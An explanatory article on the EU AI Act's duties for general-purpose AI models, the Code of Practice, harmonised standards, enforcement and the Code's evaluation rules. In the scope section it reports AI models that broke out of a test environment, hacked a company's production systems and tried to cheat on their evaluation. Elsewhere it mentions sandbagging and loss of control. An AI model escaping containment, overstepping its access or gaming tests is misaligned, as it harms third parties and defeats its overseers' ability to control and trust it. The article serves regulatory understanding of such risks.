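# The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI and the Harmonised Standards Meant to Follow It

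## The duties on the most capable AI models and who enforces them

The AI Act is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The EU published it in July 2024, and a second regulation, the AI Omnibus, changed parts of it from 27 July 2026. Most of the Act deals with AI systems, meaning finished applications such as software that sorts CVs or scores exams. The European Commission's overview of the law, *AI Act*, sets out four levels of risk for these systems, from minimal risk to uses that the EU bans.

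A separate chapter of the AI Act covers the models on which applications are built. Bertuzzi (2026), in *EU rules on AI models become enforceable*, traces the chapter to the public launch of ChatGPT in 2022, after which EU legislators decided to regulate large language models as well as the products built on them. Companies with the most capable models must now test them for dangers, among other duties, but the Act contains very little about how to test. A voluntary code of practice currently supplies the detail. The Act allows a European technical standard to replace the code in this role, though as of October 2026 the Commission had not asked for one.

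### Which models the rules cover

The Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many different systems or applications. OpenAI's GPT models and Google's Gemini are the standard examples. ChatGPT is a system that contains a GPT model.

"Significant generality" is hard to measure, so the Commission uses a rule of thumb based on training compute, the total arithmetic used to train a model. Compute is counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), each roughly one addition or multiplication. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on its guidelines, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. The rule has exceptions in both directions. The law firm Quinn Emanuel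 gives the example of a model that only plays chess or transcribes speech, which would not count regardless of its training compute. The firm expects litigation over where generality begins.

The duties fall on the provider, which is whoever develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. The provider doesn't have to be based in the EU. A company that fine-tunes someone else's model becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original.

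A model counts as placed on the market when it is offered as a download, through a cloud service or programming interface, or as part of the provider's own products. Unreleased models are a harder case, because the definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes those used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market. In July 2026, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The Chinese business-news site Huxiu, in *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), treats the exclusion as a structural gap, since a model can do this kind of damage while still in internal testing. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns companies not to assume that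 anything they keep in-house is out of scope.

The Commission's reading partly supports Andrš. It counts internal use of a model as placing it on the market if the internal process is essential to a product or service for third parties, or affects the rights of people in the EU. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) adds that the exemption for purely internal use does not apply to models with systemic risk. This still does not cover a model that a company has only tested, and in that case the argument in Huxiu has some force.

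### When a model poses systemic risk

Systemic risk is the risk of large-scale harm specific to the most capable general-purpose models. Under the Act's definition, the risk must have a significant impact on the EU market because of either the models' reach or actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The harm must also be able to spread at scale through the products that other companies build on the model.

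A model falls into this category if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. The criteria include the size and quality of the training data, the number of parameters and the number of registered users.

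Compute is only an indirect measure of what a model can do, so providers can challenge the presumption. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold, or of learning that a model will meet it, and can argue in the same notification that the model is less capable than its compute suggests. The extra duties apply from the moment the model meets the threshold, including while the Commission considers the argument, and end only if the Commission accepts it and informs the provider.

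### How many models and providers that is

The best public count comes from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development. It identified 33 publicly disclosed models, from 12 developers, trained with at least 10^25 FLOP, and 22 more that it thinks are below that threshold but cannot rule out. Epoch AI rates only nine of the 33 compute estimates as high-precision and marks ten as speculative, since many developers do not publish their training compute. It inferred some estimates from benchmark scores, a method that was off by a factor of 2.2 on average when checked against known cases.

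The count is also not a legal register. One of the 33 models was still in training at the time, and some may never have been available in the EU. More importantly, the newest entries date from mid-2025, so the count misses well over a year of releases. Today's number must be higher, probably much higher. Epoch AI separately projects around 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP, ten times the EU's threshold, by the start of 2027. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts between 103 and 306 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028.

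The number of providers is even less certain. Huxiu reported that in August 2026 the Commission sent information requests to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and more than 30 others. The Commission did not publish the list, and the recipients included providers whose models fall below the systemic-risk threshold.

The threshold for "systemic" AI models may change. France and Germany wanted it raised to ease the burden on local firms, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). The European Commission can change it alone through a delegated act. By April 2026 it had not committed to doing so, even though tens of further models were about to cross the threshold, according to *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026). The Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* describes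 the threshold as under review.

### The four duties

The European Commission's *Article 53*, the official consolidated text, requires every provider of a general-purpose model to keep technical documentation that covers how it tested the model and the results, give information to the companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless their models pose systemic risk.

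For models with systemic risk, the EU AI Act's *Article 55* adds four duties in its first paragraph. The provider must:

- evaluate the model "in accordance with standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", which includes carrying out and documenting adversarial testing, where testers deliberately try to provoke harmful behaviour or get round the safeguards;
- assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, including their sources, whether they come from the model's development, its release or its use;
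- keep track of serious incidents and report them, with possible corrective measures, to the AI Office and where appropriate to national authorities, "without undue delay";
- give the model and its physical infrastructure an adequate level of cybersecurity.

A model evaluation tests what a model can do (a capability) or what it tends to do (a propensity). For example, it might test whether a model can find and exploit a flaw in a company's network, or whether the model would do so unasked because that was the quickest way to finish a task. The Hugging Face break-in involved both capability and propensity, and it happened during an evaluation on which, by Stan's account, the models were trying to cheat.

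The other duties depend on this one, because a provider that has not found out what its model can do has little basis for assessing the risks or deciding how well to guard the model against theft.

### Dates, powers and fines

The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It promised that during that first year it would treat companies that had signed the code of practice but not yet implemented all of it as acting in good faith. Models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025, including most of those on Epoch AI's list, have until 2 August 2027 to comply. WSGR Data Advisor (2026) advises providers to work out which of their models qualify for this later deadline and to record their reasoning.

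The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises the providers of these models. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes three escalating powers. The Office can demand documents and information. If those are not enough, it can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, with access to the model and its source code. Finally, it can require a provider to comply, to reduce a risk or, at the extreme, to withdraw the model from the market.

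The maximum fine is 3 percent of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Christoph puts 3 percent of turnover at more than €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company. The Commission imposes these fines itself. By contrast, national authorities in 27 countries enforce EU data protection law, and Christoph blames that arrangement for slow and uneven enforcement.

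The European Commission calls "technical compliance dialogues" with providers its first tool of choice and keeps its formal powers for cases where dialogue falls short. But it soon began using those powers. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that it sent the first formal requests on 24 August 2026, with additional questions about Article 55 for providers of systemic-risk models. In November, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) relayed a report that the Commission had gone back to OpenAI and Anthropic to ask how many safety incidents they had had, where these affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in response.

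Staffing is the weak point. By Stan's count, the unit that has the new powers had 36 people in July 2026. Christoph cites a report by the organisation Pour Demain that recommended at least 160 staff by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models. Outside help makes up part of the difference. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) mentions a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts and a lead scientific adviser from Oxford.

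### Who supplies the missing detail

Article 55 does not specify how to test whether a model could, for example, help an attacker break into a hospital's network, or what result would be bad enough to delay its release. The provider has to choose the tasks, the tools the model may use, the number of attempts and whether to switch the safeguards off. The Commission has named the main risks it has in mind, including chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation, but this list does not specify how to test for them.

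Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims*, argues that the gap leaves providers to decide what "safe" means, which evaluations count as conclusive and when to stop testing, without having to disclose that these are decisions. There was still a good reason to keep such matters out of the statute, as the 10^25 threshold shows. Legislators wrote that technical number into the Act, and governments were pressing to change it about a year after publication.

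Two kinds of document can supply the detail instead. One is the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published on 10 July 2025. Signing is voluntary, and most leading Western developers have signed, but Meta has not. The code's Safety and Security chapter covers models with systemic risk. Providers may rely on it to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard is published.

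A harmonised standard is a European standard that a standards body drafts at the Commission's request to support an EU law. A provider that follows one is presumed to comply with the duties it covers, which is a stronger legal benefit than the Code of Practice offers. The European Parliament research service's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) confirms that the Commission had not yet requested any standard for general-purpose models.

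The AI Office oversees the Code, and the member states have a say through the AI Board, where their representatives meet the Commission. The standards come from CEN and CENELEC, two European bodies whose members are the national standards bodies and electrotechnical committees. Their joint committee on artificial intelligence, JTC 21, drafts them. Its work for the AI Act so far concerns high-risk AI systems, for which the Commission first requested standards in May 2023.

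## How a code and a harmonised standard each count as proof of compliance

A provider of a model with systemic risk must meet the four duties in Article 55 of the EU AI Act and be able to show that it has met them. Article 55(2) offers three ways to show this. The provider may rely on a code of practice until a harmonised standard is published, follow a harmonised standard, or demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance" for the Commission to assess. Article 53(4) sets out the same routes for the duties that cover all general-purpose models, such as technical documentation and the copyright policy.

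A provider has the same duties whichever route it uses to show compliance. In a Q&A updated in July 2026, the European Commission describes the Code as guidance that creates no new obligations and does not extend existing ones. A company that refuses to sign the Code must still evaluate its models. The route affects how much the provider has to prove, and how much the AI Office has to prove if it disagrees.

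### Relying on the Code

A company signs the Code by sending the AI Office a form signed by someone who can bind the company, such as a senior executive. There is no deadline for signing, and according to the European Commission a signatory can withdraw at any time. A company can also leave out chapters, but it then can't use the Code to prove that it complies with the duties those chapters cover. If it signs only the Safety and Security chapter, for example, it can rely on the Code for Article 55 but must prove compliance with Article 53 another way.

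The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) attach the benefits of a code to providers that "adhere" to it, which means carrying out its measures and being open about them, so signing alone does not prove compliance. A signatory therefore submits the documents and reports that the Code calls for, and the AI Office checks them against the Code. If the measures are in place, the signatory can use them to argue that it has met the corresponding duty.

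That argument works only if the Code is adequate, so the Act requires a published judgement on whether a code covers the duties in Articles 53 and 55. The Commission gave its judgement in an opinion of 1 August 2025. CADE's *EU Commission endorses General-Purpose AI Code of Practice as tool for compliance* reports that the Commission found that the Code, with 12 commitments in three chapters, "adequately covers" both articles. The Commission acknowledged that the Code has no formal key performance indicators, or measures of whether the commitments are working, which Article 56 calls for "as appropriate". It decided that the reporting commitments were adequate for the time being. The opinion left the AI Board to make its own assessment, and Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation, records that both bodies found the Code adequate.

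In this adequacy assessment, the Commission judged the Code's text and did not examine any company's tests. It can reassess the Code later, and its opinion has no binding force under the EU treaties.

### Why the Code gives no presumption of conformity

Summaries of the Code often state that signatories benefit from a presumption of conformity. They do not. Under a presumption of conformity, the authority has to start from the position that the provider complies, and has to produce evidence if it disagrees. Article 55(2) attaches this effect to harmonised standards only. The European Commission drew the same line in its 2025 guidelines, and in July 2026 the EU's legislators confirmed it. In recital 41 of the AI Omnibus, formally the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), they wrote that codes of practice have "limited legal effect" and "do not grant a presumption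 of conformity". (Recitals are the numbered paragraphs at the front of an EU law that explain the reasons for it.)

Unlike a harmonised standard, the Code gives providers no legal presumption of conformity. The two are easy to confuse because Article 55(2) covers them in adjacent sentences. The Commission has also promised to concentrate on whether signatories follow the Code, which can make the two look alike in everyday supervision. But if the Commission doubts that following the Code was enough, it can treat a signatory's adherence as one piece of evidence among others and reach its own conclusion, without first having to overturn a presumption.

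Even so, the Commission has publicly concluded that the Code covers the duties in Article 55. If a signatory had carried out every relevant measure properly, the Commission would have to explain why measures it found adequate in general were inadequate for this model. A signatory that had carried them out badly, or only on paper, could not use the Commission's conclusion as a defence.

### Following a harmonised standard

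Article 40(1) of the AI Act, reproduced as amended in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 40*, creates the presumption of conformity. The presumption begins only when the Commission publishes a reference to the standard in the Official Journal, the EU's gazette. Before then, companies can buy and use a standard that CEN and CENELEC have finished, but it carries no presumption under the Act. Under Recital 117 of the original Act, reproduced in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 56 Codes of Practice*, the AI Office is also expected to have assessed the standard as suitable to cover the relevant duties.

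Article 40(1) grants the presumption of conformity only "to the extent that those standards cover those requirements or obligations". A standard on model evaluation would help a provider show that it meets the evaluation duty in Article 55, but not the duties on cybersecurity and incident reporting. The same limit applies within a single duty. If a standard specified how to document a test but not which tools the model may use during it, the provider could not cite the standard to show that it had chosen the right tools.

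Harmonised standards do not cover every duty the Act places on providers of general-purpose models. Article 40(1) refers to Sections 2 and 3 of the chapter on these models, which contain Articles 53 to 55. A company that fully complied with a harmonised standard would still have to notify the Commission that a model had crossed the compute threshold, as Section 1 requires. It would also have to answer information requests and open its models for evaluation under the Act's enforcement provisions.

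The Act does not prescribe a certificate for general-purpose models, so a provider would presumably state in its technical documentation which standard it had followed and keep supporting records. The AI Office could ask for those records and dispute whether the provider had followed the standard, or whether the standard covered the point at issue. If the provider was right on both, the AI Office would have to show that the provider had still failed to meet the duty.

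No provider can rely on a harmonised standard yet, because the European Commission has not requested one for general-purpose AI models. In the meantime, the Commission may take into account whether a provider has implemented other relevant technical standards, for example on cybersecurity or governance. An international standard that the Commission has never cited can therefore support a provider's case, but the provider still bears the burden of proving compliance.

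### Showing alternative adequate means

Meta follows neither a code nor a harmonised standard. According to the European Commission, a company in this position must present arguments that its methods are adequate, and the Commission assesses them.

Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that does not follow the Code has to report its measures to the AI Office and is expected to explain how they ensure that it meets its obligations. The Commission suggests a gap analysis, which compares the company's measures with those in the Code. It also warns that such companies may receive more requests for information and for access to their models throughout a model's lifecycle, because the AI Office initially knows less about how they work. These requests include questions about changes to a model after its release.

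In a gap analysis, even a company that rejected the Code compares its own measures with the Code's. The guidelines that suggest this analysis are not binding, so a company could instead argue directly from the text of Article 55. But the authority has already found the Code's measures adequate and may question any departure from them. In return, the company gets more freedom. For example, it can base its case on a testing method that the Code's drafters did not foresee, without waiting for the Code to be updated.

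The burden of proof on this route is on the company, since Article 55(2) states that such providers "shall demonstrate" their alternative means. A company that fails to do so may have broken the Act, however good its tests are. The enforcement overview on artificialintelligenceact.eu, a website run by the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, indirectly supports this by arguing that the "relevant provisions" whose infringement can lead to a fine probably include procedural duties as well as the substantive ones in Articles 53 and 55. No court has ruled on the question.

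### What the AI Omnibus changed, and the word "approved"

Under the original Article 56(6), the AI Office and the AI Board had to assess whether a code covered the duties in Articles 53 and 55, and publish the result. The Commission could then approve the code by an implementing act, a binding measure that a committee of member-state representatives votes on before the Commission adopts it. Approval would have given the code "a general validity within the Union".

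The Act did not define that phrase. It could have meant that a code would bind companies that had not signed it, or only that authorities everywhere in the EU would have to recognise it. The European Commission's guidelines repeated the phrase without explaining it. By contrast, they stated that "common rules", a fallback in Article 56(9) if a code was missing or inadequate, would apply to all providers.

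The AI Omnibus removed the power to approve a code. Under the amended text, reproduced in Holistic AI's *Article 56 Codes of Practice*, the Commission assesses a code's adequacy itself, "taking utmost account of the opinion of the Board". Member states have lost some influence, because their representatives on the AI Board now advise on the assessment instead of sharing in it, and there is no longer a committee vote on approval. In recital 41, the European Parliament and Council explained that they wanted to reserve implementing acts for cases that strictly require them, and that a code with limited legal effect did not need one.

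But the legislators did not amend Article 55(2). Its last sentence still requires providers to demonstrate alternative adequate means of compliance if they do not follow an "approved code of practice" or do not comply with a harmonised standard. Read literally, the "or" applies this requirement even to providers that follow the Code but no standard, which at present means every signatory. This cannot be the intention, because the paragraph begins by allowing providers to rely on a code, and recital 117 presents alternative means as an option for providers that choose to use neither a code nor a standard.

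The word "approved" is harder to apply, because the only approval Article 56 mentioned before the Omnibus was an implementing act, which the Commission can no longer adopt. On a strict reading, no code can now count as approved, and even a company that has signed the Code and fully followed it has to justify its compliance in the same way as Meta, which refused to sign.

Recital 41 indicates that providers are meant to be able to rely on codes that have passed the adequacy assessment under Article 56(6), so "approved" now has to mean "assessed as adequate". However, EU courts use recitals to interpret the articles of a law, and a recital cannot override an article. This recital also seems to cite the wrong provision. It refers to reliance on codes under "Article 53(4) and Article 54(2)", but Article 54 is about the representatives that non-EU companies have to appoint in the EU. The legislators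 almost certainly meant Article 55(2). A lawyer could still argue that the recital, as printed, covers reliance on the Code only for the Article 53 duties and not for the systemic-risk duties.

The articles support the intended answer better than the recital does. The first sentence of Article 55(2) allows providers to rely on "codes of practice within the meaning of Article 56" and does not mention approval. The adequacy assessment is now the only formal judgement on a code under Article 56, and it must cover the duties in both Article 53 and Article 55. Article 89 gives the AI Office the task of monitoring adherence to approved codes, which would have no purpose if no approved code could exist. The Commission has also treated an adequate code as sufficient since July 2025. A court that adopted the strict reading would have to conclude that the legislators accidentally abolished the Code's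 main use in a regulation meant to simplify compliance.

The intended reading is therefore fairly secure, although only the Court of Justice can settle it. The assessment predates the Omnibus, but this matters little because the older procedure was more demanding, giving the Board an equal part. If the Court rejected this reading, signatories would lose less than it seems. They would have to demonstrate alternative adequate means of compliance, and their evidence would be that they follow a code the Commission has found adequate.

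### Common specifications

Article 55(2) does not mention common specifications, which are technical rules that the Commission adopts itself, by implementing act, when the standards bodies have not delivered the standards. A provider that follows common specifications also gets a presumption of conformity, again only for the duties they cover.

The conditions, in the official text at the European Commission's *Article 41*, make this a last resort. The Commission must first have asked at least one European standards body to draft a harmonised standard. That request must then have failed in one of four ways:

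- none of the standards bodies accepted it;
- the standard did not arrive by the deadline;
- the standard did too little to address concerns about fundamental rights;
- the standard did not comply with the request.

In addition, the Official Journal must contain no reference to a harmonised standard on the same duties, and none can be expected within a reasonable period. The Commission has to consult an advisory forum, notify the committee that oversees EU standardisation, and put the draft to a vote of member-state representatives.

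The Commission cannot yet adopt common specifications for general-purpose models, because it has never requested a standard for them. Even if it were dissatisfied with the Code, it would have to request a standard and wait for one of the four failures before it could replace the Code with common specifications. A standards body that accepted the request would have until the deadline to deliver the standard.

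Common specifications would also be harder to depart from than the Code. Under Article 41(5), a provider that does not follow them must justify that its own solution meets the duties "to a level at least equivalent", whereas a company that stays outside the Code only has to show that its means are adequate. Common specifications are temporary, since the Commission must repeal them, or the overlapping parts, once it cites a harmonised standard on the same duties.

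### What a signature is worth in supervision and fines

The main benefit of signing the Code is narrower supervision. The European Commission intends to focus on monitoring whether signatories adhere to the Code, and it expects to trust them more because they are open about what they do. The AI Office still has the same powers over signatories as over any other provider.

The first round of enforcement suggests that signing the Code does not spare a company from scrutiny. In August 2026 the Commission sent information requests to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, all of which have signed. There is no public list of recipients, so outsiders cannot yet compare how many questions the Commission puts to signatories and to other companies.

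Other parties can also prompt scrutiny of a provider, whether or not it has signed the code. The overview on artificialintelligenceact.eu argues that these parties become more important if the Commission looks less closely at signatories. National authorities investigating an AI system can ask the Commission to use its powers against the provider of the underlying model. Companies that build on a model can file a complaint about its provider. The Scientific Panel can issue a formal alert by simple majority, and the AI Office then has two weeks to decide whether to act.

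Signing the Code can also affect the size of a fine. Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, the Commission may fine a provider that intentionally or negligently infringes the Act, fails to answer a request properly, fails to carry out a required measure or refuses access to a model. A signatory that breaks a commitment in the Code can be fined only if it has also done one of these things. When setting the amount, the Commission considers the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement, and must also take into account commitments the provider has made in a code of practice.

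Article 101 requires the Commission to consider a provider's commitments under the Code but does not specify that they reduce the fine. The Commission's guidelines go a little further and treat them as a possible mitigating factor, but only if the provider has implemented them, and only "depending on the specific circumstances". Neither text gives a percentage. A company that signed the Code and ignored it could hardly expect a lower fine, and the Commission might even count the broken commitments against it under Article 101.

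Every provider has the same protection in these proceedings. The Commission has to send its preliminary findings and hear the provider before it decides, and the Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

### One challenge to three providers

Suppose three companies have each tested a new model on 40 tasks that involve breaking into a simulated corporate network. Each company gave its model five attempts per task and a basic set of hacking tools. Each model completed three tasks, and each company concluded that its model would be of little help to a real attacker and released it. One company follows the Code. Another follows a hypothetical harmonised standard on model evaluation that has been cited in the Official Journal. The third relies on its own testing policy as an alternative adequate means of compliance.

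Businesses that use the models then complain to the AI Office that the models get into far more networks when given better tools and 50 attempts. The AI Office suspects that all three companies underestimated what their models can do and so failed to evaluate them with methods "reflecting the state of the art", as Article 55 requires. It sends all three the same request for their test records and their reasons for using five attempts. Each company has to answer, and an incomplete or misleading answer can lead to a fine, whichever route to compliance the company chose.

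The company that follows the Code replies that it carried out the Code's measures on evaluation, and points to the reports it has already submitted. The AI Office first checks whether this is true. If the Code required stronger tools or more attempts than the company used, the company did not adhere to the Code on this point and loses its main argument. If the company did everything the Code required, the AI Office can still decide that five attempts were too few, but it has to explain why the test fell short even though the Code's measures are adequate.

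The law presumes that a company following the standard has met its duty, but only on the points the standard covers. If the standard prescribes five attempts and that set of tools, the presumption applies to both, and the AI Office has to rebut it. The office would need evidence that the test fell short of the state of the art despite following the standard, and the complaints alone might not be enough. If the standard only requires companies to choose a number of attempts and record their reasons, the presumption covers the record-keeping, and the company still has to justify choosing five, as it would without the standard.

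The company with its own policy has to justify the number of attempts on its own. It might show that extra attempts made no difference to its earlier models, or that the tasks were harder than those other developers use. If the AI Office remains unconvinced, the company has not demonstrated that its means were adequate. A gap analysis could weaken the company's case if it recorded that the Code called for more thorough testing and that the company decided against it, because the AI Office would then have written evidence that the company knew of the stricter practice.

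Now suppose the AI Office tests the models itself, which it may do when a provider's information is insufficient or when it is investigating a systemic risk. Each model completes 25 of the 40 tasks. If the AI Office had hired an outside evaluator, the companies might dispute the result, because the Commission has said it will allow for inconsistent methods among such evaluators while the field is still developing. If the result stands, though, the companies' different routes to compliance no longer protect them from having to act. Once an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk, the Commission can require a provider to reduce that risk, even if the provider met all its duties when it tested the model.

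How a company chose to show compliance would still matter if the Commission sought to fine it over the original tests, because the Commission has to find that the company was at least negligent. Negligence would be difficult to establish against a company that had used the number of attempts in a cited standard, and easier to establish against the company whose own gap analysis had warned it. For the signatory, much would depend on how precisely the Code specifies the tools and the number of attempts, since a company that has followed a vague measure may still have to defend the details of its test.

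## What the Code requires of model evaluation and how it has been applied

The Code's Safety and Security chapter requires signatories to follow a procedure, meet some general quality standards, and explain their choices to the AI Office. The Code does not specify the number of attempts or the tools for any test. If a signatory gave its model five attempts at breaking into a simulated network, no clause would settle whether five was enough.

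*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out this procedure in ten commitments, followed by a glossary and four appendices. Model evaluation is covered in Measure 3.2, which is short, and in about three pages of Appendix 3. Most of the other commitments depend on the evaluation results.

### From framework to release decision

A signatory starts by writing a Safety and Security Framework, which describes how the company assesses and reduces systemic risks across all its models. The Framework must state which risks the company would accept, what safeguards it would add as its models become more capable, who is responsible, and when it will run extra tests during development. The company must finalise the Framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission about a model, and at least two weeks before releasing it. METR's *Example Safety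 and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) shows what one might look like for an imaginary developer. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, based the example mainly on the Code but warns that it may not fully comply.

The company then identifies the systemic risks of the particular model. Every signatory has to consider four:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks:** the model makes it much easier to develop or use such weapons, or makes an attack or accident much worse.
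- **Loss of control:** people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
- **Cyber offence:** the model enables sophisticated cyber-attacks on a large scale, for example against critical infrastructure.
- **Harmful manipulation:** the model distorts the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of important decision-makers, through persuasion, deception or personal targeting.

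The company also has to look for further risks. The Code's examples range from major accidents to concentration of power. For each risk it identifies, the company writes scenarios of how the harm could happen, such as a criminal gang using the model to break into hospital networks.

The company then analyses the risks by evaluating the model, gathering other evidence such as records of past incidents, working out the steps by which each scenario could unfold, and estimating how likely and severe the harm would be. The estimate can be a probability or a word such as "moderate" or "critical".

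The company compares the results with the risk tiers in its Framework. Tiers are compulsory for the four specified risks. They must be measurable and defined by what a model can do, and at least one must lie above the level the model has reached. A tier for cyber offence might be "breaks into a well-defended corporate network without human help". The company decides where to set each tier and only has to justify the choice. It must also add a safety margin in case its tests missed something. Two signatories could therefore get identical results from equally capable models, and one could release its model while the other held back.

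If the company finds a risk unacceptable, it may not go on developing, releasing or using the model until it has reduced the risk, for example by adding safeguards or limiting access. It then has to repeat the assessment. If it finds the risks acceptable, it can release the model, and it gives its reasons to the AI Office in a Model Report. The report describes the tests, the results and the methods used to get the best performance out of the model. It also includes at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and the AI Office can ask for more. The report is due by the day of release, although the AI Office can accept a short interim version and wait up to 15 business days for the rest.

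Signatories must complete this full procedure before they release a model, and again if something seriously undermines their reasons for considering the model safe. Between these points, they run lighter tests, such as automated benchmarks, at times chosen in advance. The lighter tests do not have to meet the standards in Appendix 3, so testing can be weaker during much of a model's development than it is before release.

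### What a full evaluation has to achieve

Measure 3.2 requires evaluations that are "at least state-of-the-art". It lists possible methods, including question sets, benchmarks and adversarial testing. It also lists human uplift studies, which compare how well people perform a task with and without the model, and model organisms, which are models that researchers train to have a dangerous trait so that they can study it. The company may choose among these methods, but it must include some open-ended testing, in which testers explore the model's behaviour and look for surprises, so a fixed set of tasks would not be enough on its own, however many attempts the company allowed.

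#### Scientific rigour

Appendix 3.1 requires model evaluations to be internally valid, externally valid and reproducible. An evaluation is internally valid if its result is accurate for the test itself. The glossary suggests showing this through large enough samples, repeated runs under different conditions, and checks that the test questions were not in the training data. An evaluation is externally valid if its result is a good guide to the model's behaviour outside the test, so companies should document how the test environment differs from the real world. An evaluation is reproducible if other people can get consistent results with the same data, code and conditions.

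The glossary lists ways a company "may" show these properties, but sets no error rate or minimum sample size. In the earlier example, a model completed three of 40 tasks. If those tasks were a random sample of similar ones, the 95 percent confidence interval for the model's true success rate would run from about 2 to 20 percent. The company has to allow for this uncertainty in its safety margin, but the Code does not specify how narrow the interval must be for the company to rely on the result.

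#### Getting the model to do its best

Models often perform far below their potential in tests because the prompt is poor or they lack a tool they need. Elicitation means drawing out what a model can do, for example by giving it more computing time, fine-tuning it, or adding scaffolding (software that lets it plan and use tools). Appendix 3.2 requires signatories to use at least state-of-the-art elicitation and to minimise the risk that the model deceives the testers, for example by sandbagging (deliberately performing badly).

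The Code requires elicitation to match both what the people in the company's misuse scenarios could do and how the company expects customers to use the model, including the tools they would connect to it. If the company knows that similar models already run with certain tools, it must test with equivalent tools unless it can rule out such use.

The number of attempts a model gets in an evaluation shows how much these requirements matter. Suppose a model has a 2 percent chance of getting into a network on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. Its chance of succeeding at least once is about 10 percent with five attempts (1 − 0.98⁵) and about 64 percent with 50. A signatory whose scenario includes a criminal who can cheaply run the model 50 times could not defend stopping at five attempts, unless it could show in another way that further attempts would add little. Five might be reasonable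 if the scenario assumed that repeated failures would alert the network's defenders.

But the company writes the scenario, so it has a lot of influence over how strong the attacker is. The Code is more specific about the attackers that companies must guard their own models against. Its glossary defines outside groups without state backing as having several months, up to €1 million, and roughly the skill of ten experienced cybersecurity professionals. The Code has no similar definition for people who might misuse a model after its release. Including one would have made the elicitation clause much easier to check.

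#### Testers, time and access

Appendix 3.4 requires evaluation teams to combine technical skill with knowledge of the risk in question. Suitable qualifications include a relevant PhD or three years' work in the field. Teams need enough computing power and staff, and enough engineering support to find software bugs that make a model look weaker than it is. Where appropriate, they should also have access to the model's internal workings, its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before answering) and the version with the fewest safeguards. The Code describes at least 20 business days of evaluation time as appropriate for most risks and methods, though a company could argue for less.

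The team also has to test the safeguards if the decision to release depends on them. A company that considers its model safe because it refuses dangerous requests must check whether people can get round the refusals, including by fine-tuning.

#### Independent external evaluators

Appendix 3.5 also requires evaluations by outsiders. These evaluators must be independent of the company in their finances, management and operations, and the company must give them adequate access, time and resources. The company can go without outside evaluators in two cases.

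A company can skip external testing if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model with regard to the risk in question. The new model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible differences, and the company must know of nothing else that materially raises the risk. A reference model can be one that has been through the Code's full procedure, or one that was already on the market before the Code appeared, as long as the company knows it well and has no good reason to consider its risks unacceptable. A company could therefore release a small model today without external testing because it is no more capable than a model from early 2025 that no outsider ever tested. This exception is sensible for cheaper versions of existing models but is of little use to a company releasing the most capable model yet.

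The company can also go ahead if it searched early and still failed to appoint a qualified evaluator. The Code's example of such a search is a public call open for 20 business days. The company must then count the missing evaluation as extra uncertainty and justify its absence in the Model Report. The drafters had a reason to include this exception, because few organisations can test a frontier model for CBRN risks. Its effect depends largely on whether the AI Office checks how seriously the company searched.

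External evaluation continues after a model's release. Signatories must give a suitable number of outside evaluators free access to the model's most capable released versions and to versions with fewer safeguards, unless the "similarly safe" exception applies. Signatories may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the agreed rules, and normally cannot delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days.

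### Which clauses the AI Office can check

| Subject | What the AI Office can check directly | What remains a matter of judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Framework | An unredacted copy arrived within five business days of being finalised | Whether the Framework is "state-of-the-art" |
| Risks | The assessment covers the four specified risks | Which other risks count, and how detailed the scenarios should be |
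| Test quality | Open-ended testing took place, and the report contains the random samples | Whether the tests were rigorous enough |
| Elicitation | The report describes the methods used | Whether they matched a realistic attacker |
| External evaluation | An outsider tested the model, or the report justifies the absence | Whether the evaluator was qualified, or the search serious |
| Risk tiers | At least one tier lies above the model's level | Where the tiers should be, and how wide the safety margin is |
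| Serious incidents | The first report arrived within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | When the company first had reason to suspect its model |

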